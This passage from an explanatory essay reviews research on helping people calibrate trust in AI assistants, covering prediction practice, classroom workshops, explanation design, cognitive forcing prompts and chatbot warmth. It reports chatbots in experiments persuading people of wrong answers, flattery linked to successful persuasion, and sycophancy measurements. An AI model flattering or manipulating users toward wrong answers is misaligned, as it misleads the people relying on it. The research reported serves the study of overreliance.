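So lower confidence alone saves her £300, but the saving depends on how much a mistake costs. At either level of confidence, she would skip the checks if a mistake cost £50 and check everything if it cost £200.

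She might also respond to her doubts by ignoring the assistant instead of checking it. If she would get only 8 of the 20 questions right on her own, her 12 mistakes would cost her £1,200, which is worse than trusting the assistant blindly. Similarly, although the people in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues overestimated how well they had done with ChatGPT, a remedy that made them stop using it would probably have lowered their scores.

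### Practice at predicting

To reach the last row of the table, the woman has to learn where her assistant fails. She could predict whether it will get a question right, look up the answer, and repeat this with many questions. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) recommends this kind of hands-on training, in which people learn an AI system's limits by seeing it succeed and fail.

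Li and Steyvers (2026) showed in *Learning to Trust* how quickly such practice can work. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw a simulated AI's answer about which colour had more dots, along with a confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right and got immediate feedback. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, but its confidence was related to its accuracy in a different way for each of four groups.

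| The AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Correct judgments, last 10 of 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| High when right, low when wrong | 62% | 86% |
| Generally too high | 55% | 87% |
| Generally too low | 62% | 88% |
| Low when right, high when wrong | 42% | 69% |

The experiment took a typical participant about nine minutes. People easily corrected for an AI that was too confident or not confident enough, but 44% of those with the reversed scores never really learned to use them.

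Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If the AI reports a confidence of *c*, a person believes that it is right with probability *v*, where

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how much weight they give to its confidence. After each round, they adjust their trust:

new *b* = old *b* + learning rate × (result − *v*),

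where the result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. They adjust *w* in a similar way. On average, people started with a *b* of about 0.6, so when the AI reported 50% confidence, they believed it was about 65% likely to be right. If it then turned out to be wrong, a person with a learning rate of 0.2 would lower *b* to 0.47, and next time would believe 62%. Someone who never finds out the result has nothing to put into the second equation, so in this model they learn nothing, however long they use the system.

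This system was very easy to learn, since a person who used the confidence scores perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. A chatbot's mistakes have no such simple sign, but people seem to need feedback in conversation too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to prefer the accurate chatbot.

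Even with feedback, people mostly learned how reliable the chatbot had been overall. In the first experiment, the chatbot could still persuade people of a wrong answer after arguing for the right one four times in a row. The woman's good experiences with emails could mislead her about the lease in the same way. To learn which answers to doubt, she would have to practise on different kinds of questions, including some the assistant gets wrong.

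Conversation without feedback may raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 246 people read a chatbot's instructions and predict how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and sycophancy. The participants then chatted with it for ten minutes and rated how it had behaved. The researchers compared both sets of ratings with measurements of the network's internal activity. In the first of two sessions, the ratings were further from the measurements after the chat than before it. By the end, people who had only chatted rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a 7-point scale. People who saw a display of the measurements during the second session became more accurate, and their confidence did not rise significantly.

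The rise in confidence was only just significant (p = 0.046). The measurements used to score people are also a debatable standard. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy. According to the measurements, it had been unempathetic on every turn, although its replies read as supportive. A user who wants to know how a chatbot will treat her may have good reason to go by its replies. The display also made the task easier by showing people the same kind of measurement that the researchers used to score them.

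Help during practice can get in the way of learning. In the translation game by Han and colleagues, some participants saw the translator's errors highlighted, and others saw a written transcript of the French speech. Highlighting improved results, but the participants who had it came to rely on it and learned less about where the translator fails. The transcript was better for learning, perhaps because people still had to find the errors themselves. Each group had only 15 people.

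The main drawback of prediction practice is the effort it takes to find out the right answers. The lessons can also go out of date when a company replaces the model.

### Teaching people about AI

A course could save people from discovering everything themselves. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong. In small groups, they also predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

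Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

| Behaviour | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

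The workshop pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly higher scores. They did not accept complete prompts significantly less often, so there is little sign that the workshop made them reject good suggestions. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, and did not test whether the benefits lasted beyond two days. Another 27 workshop pupils missed the test. Pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and habits did not reliably predict what they did, so a school that evaluated such a course with a questionnaire could easily miss its effect.

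Another approach is to tell people which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports that this helped people anticipate a language model's errors but did not make people and model more accurate as a team. One likely reason is that people can know an answer is probably wrong without knowing the right one. Someone with a question about her lease can check the lease itself, but someone answering a difficult factual question without other sources can only guess.

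In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a video describing AI as a machine made people better at noticing contradictions but also more confident that they could use a language model well. By contrast, students in Zemla and Corral's research rated their understanding of devices slightly lower after judging statements about mechanisms. People may come away from a clear explanation feeling that they understand, then realize that they don't when they face a difficult question. If so, a lesson about language models should probably include questions that learners struggle to answer.

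Warnings can also backfire. In Elsayed and Verheyen's experiment, students rated their understanding of ChatGPT higher after reading a warning. A notice under every conversation saying that the assistant can make mistakes may be worth having, but it could also make users feel better informed than they are.

### Correcting what people read into explanations

People often draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this with an AI system that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. A chart might show that a number in someone's application lowered their score. A reader could conclude that increasing that number would raise the score, but the chart doesn't show what would happen if it changed.

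In interviews, nine people generally read such charts correctly when the answer was there. When it was not, they often filled the gap with a plausible assumption and didn't notice that they had done so. More charts, or a chatbot that supplied them on request, did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues therefore built an assistant that responds in three steps:

1. It recognises that the user is asking for something the current explanation can't show.
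2. It tells the user so and explains why the conclusion doesn't follow.
3. It provides a different explanation that does answer the question.

In an online experiment with 316 people, this significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. Being more accurate about the explanations doesn't necessarily mean that people would make better decisions about credit.

Chatbot makers could copy the first two steps with a disclaimer like the one Sarkar proposes. The third is harder because software can calculate how a small credit model responds to each fact about an applicant, but no comparable explanation exists for most chatbot replies. If the woman asks about her lease, the app could instead direct her to the relevant clause. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took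 less effort than solving the task alone. A link to the clause would meet that condition, but a long account of the assistant's reasoning might not.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

An app could also ask the woman to write down what she thinks the lease says before it shows her the assistant's answer. If the two differ, she has a reason to read the clause. Researchers call such prompts cognitive forcing functions. They are meant to keep people from accepting answers automatically, so they could improve her decisions even if she stayed just as sure that she knows how the assistant works.

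In the research *AI Watchdog* reviews, such prompts reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three versions failed in an experiment where 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. These people may be the most likely to accept an answer without checking. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most studies of overreliance have used multiple-choice questions with one correct answer. Much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a tactful letter, has no single answer to commit to.

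Writing down an answer first is not always enough. Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues answered all 30 questions before talking to the chatbot, yet when they got no feedback, a chatbot that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time. The experiments didn't test whether answering first helps, because no group saw the chatbot's answer first. But the chatbot was more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong only among people who had been very confident in their first answer, so the prompt to write one down may help people most when they already know something about the subject. If the woman knows nothing about leases, she can only write down a guess and will have little reason to prefer it to the assistant's answer.

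These prompts also take time, and many people use a chatbot to avoid working out an answer themselves. If the app asked the woman for her opinion before every reply, she would probably start typing anything to get past the question. Similarly, Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 permission requests. It would make more sense to ask only when a mistake would have serious consequences.

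### A less human manner

If rapport inflates confidence, making chatbots less human-like should reduce it. A company could stop its assistant from claiming feelings, praising users, or using a warm tone. In the experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang, a neutral tone and a disclaimer about feelings made a chatbot seem less human-like and less trustworthy to adolescents. But the researchers did not test whether the adolescents could predict what the chatbot would do, and a drop in trust is not evidence of better understanding.

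Users would also lose much more from some of the possible limits than from others. An assistant that talks about its weekend gives users false information, and they would lose little if it stopped. Limiting praise seems reasonable too, since Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. This is only a correlation, and the chatbot may have given more praise to people who were already starting to agree with it. Removing flattery could also backfire if the assistant still agrees just as readily, since Sun and Wang's results suggest that people trust agreement more when its tone is neutral.

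Removing warmth altogether would hurt some users more than others. The adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot also had poorer relationships and more stress. For a lonely user, a kind reply after a bad day may matter more than a small improvement in calibration. She may also be more likely to see the chatbot as a person, so she could both benefit from less warmth and miss it.

An assistant could be warm when the woman describes her day and plain when she asks about her lease. The difficult case is a message that does both, such as one saying she has lost her job and asking whether she can get out of the lease. She would probably want sympathy, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models made extra mistakes, and more of them when the message was sad.
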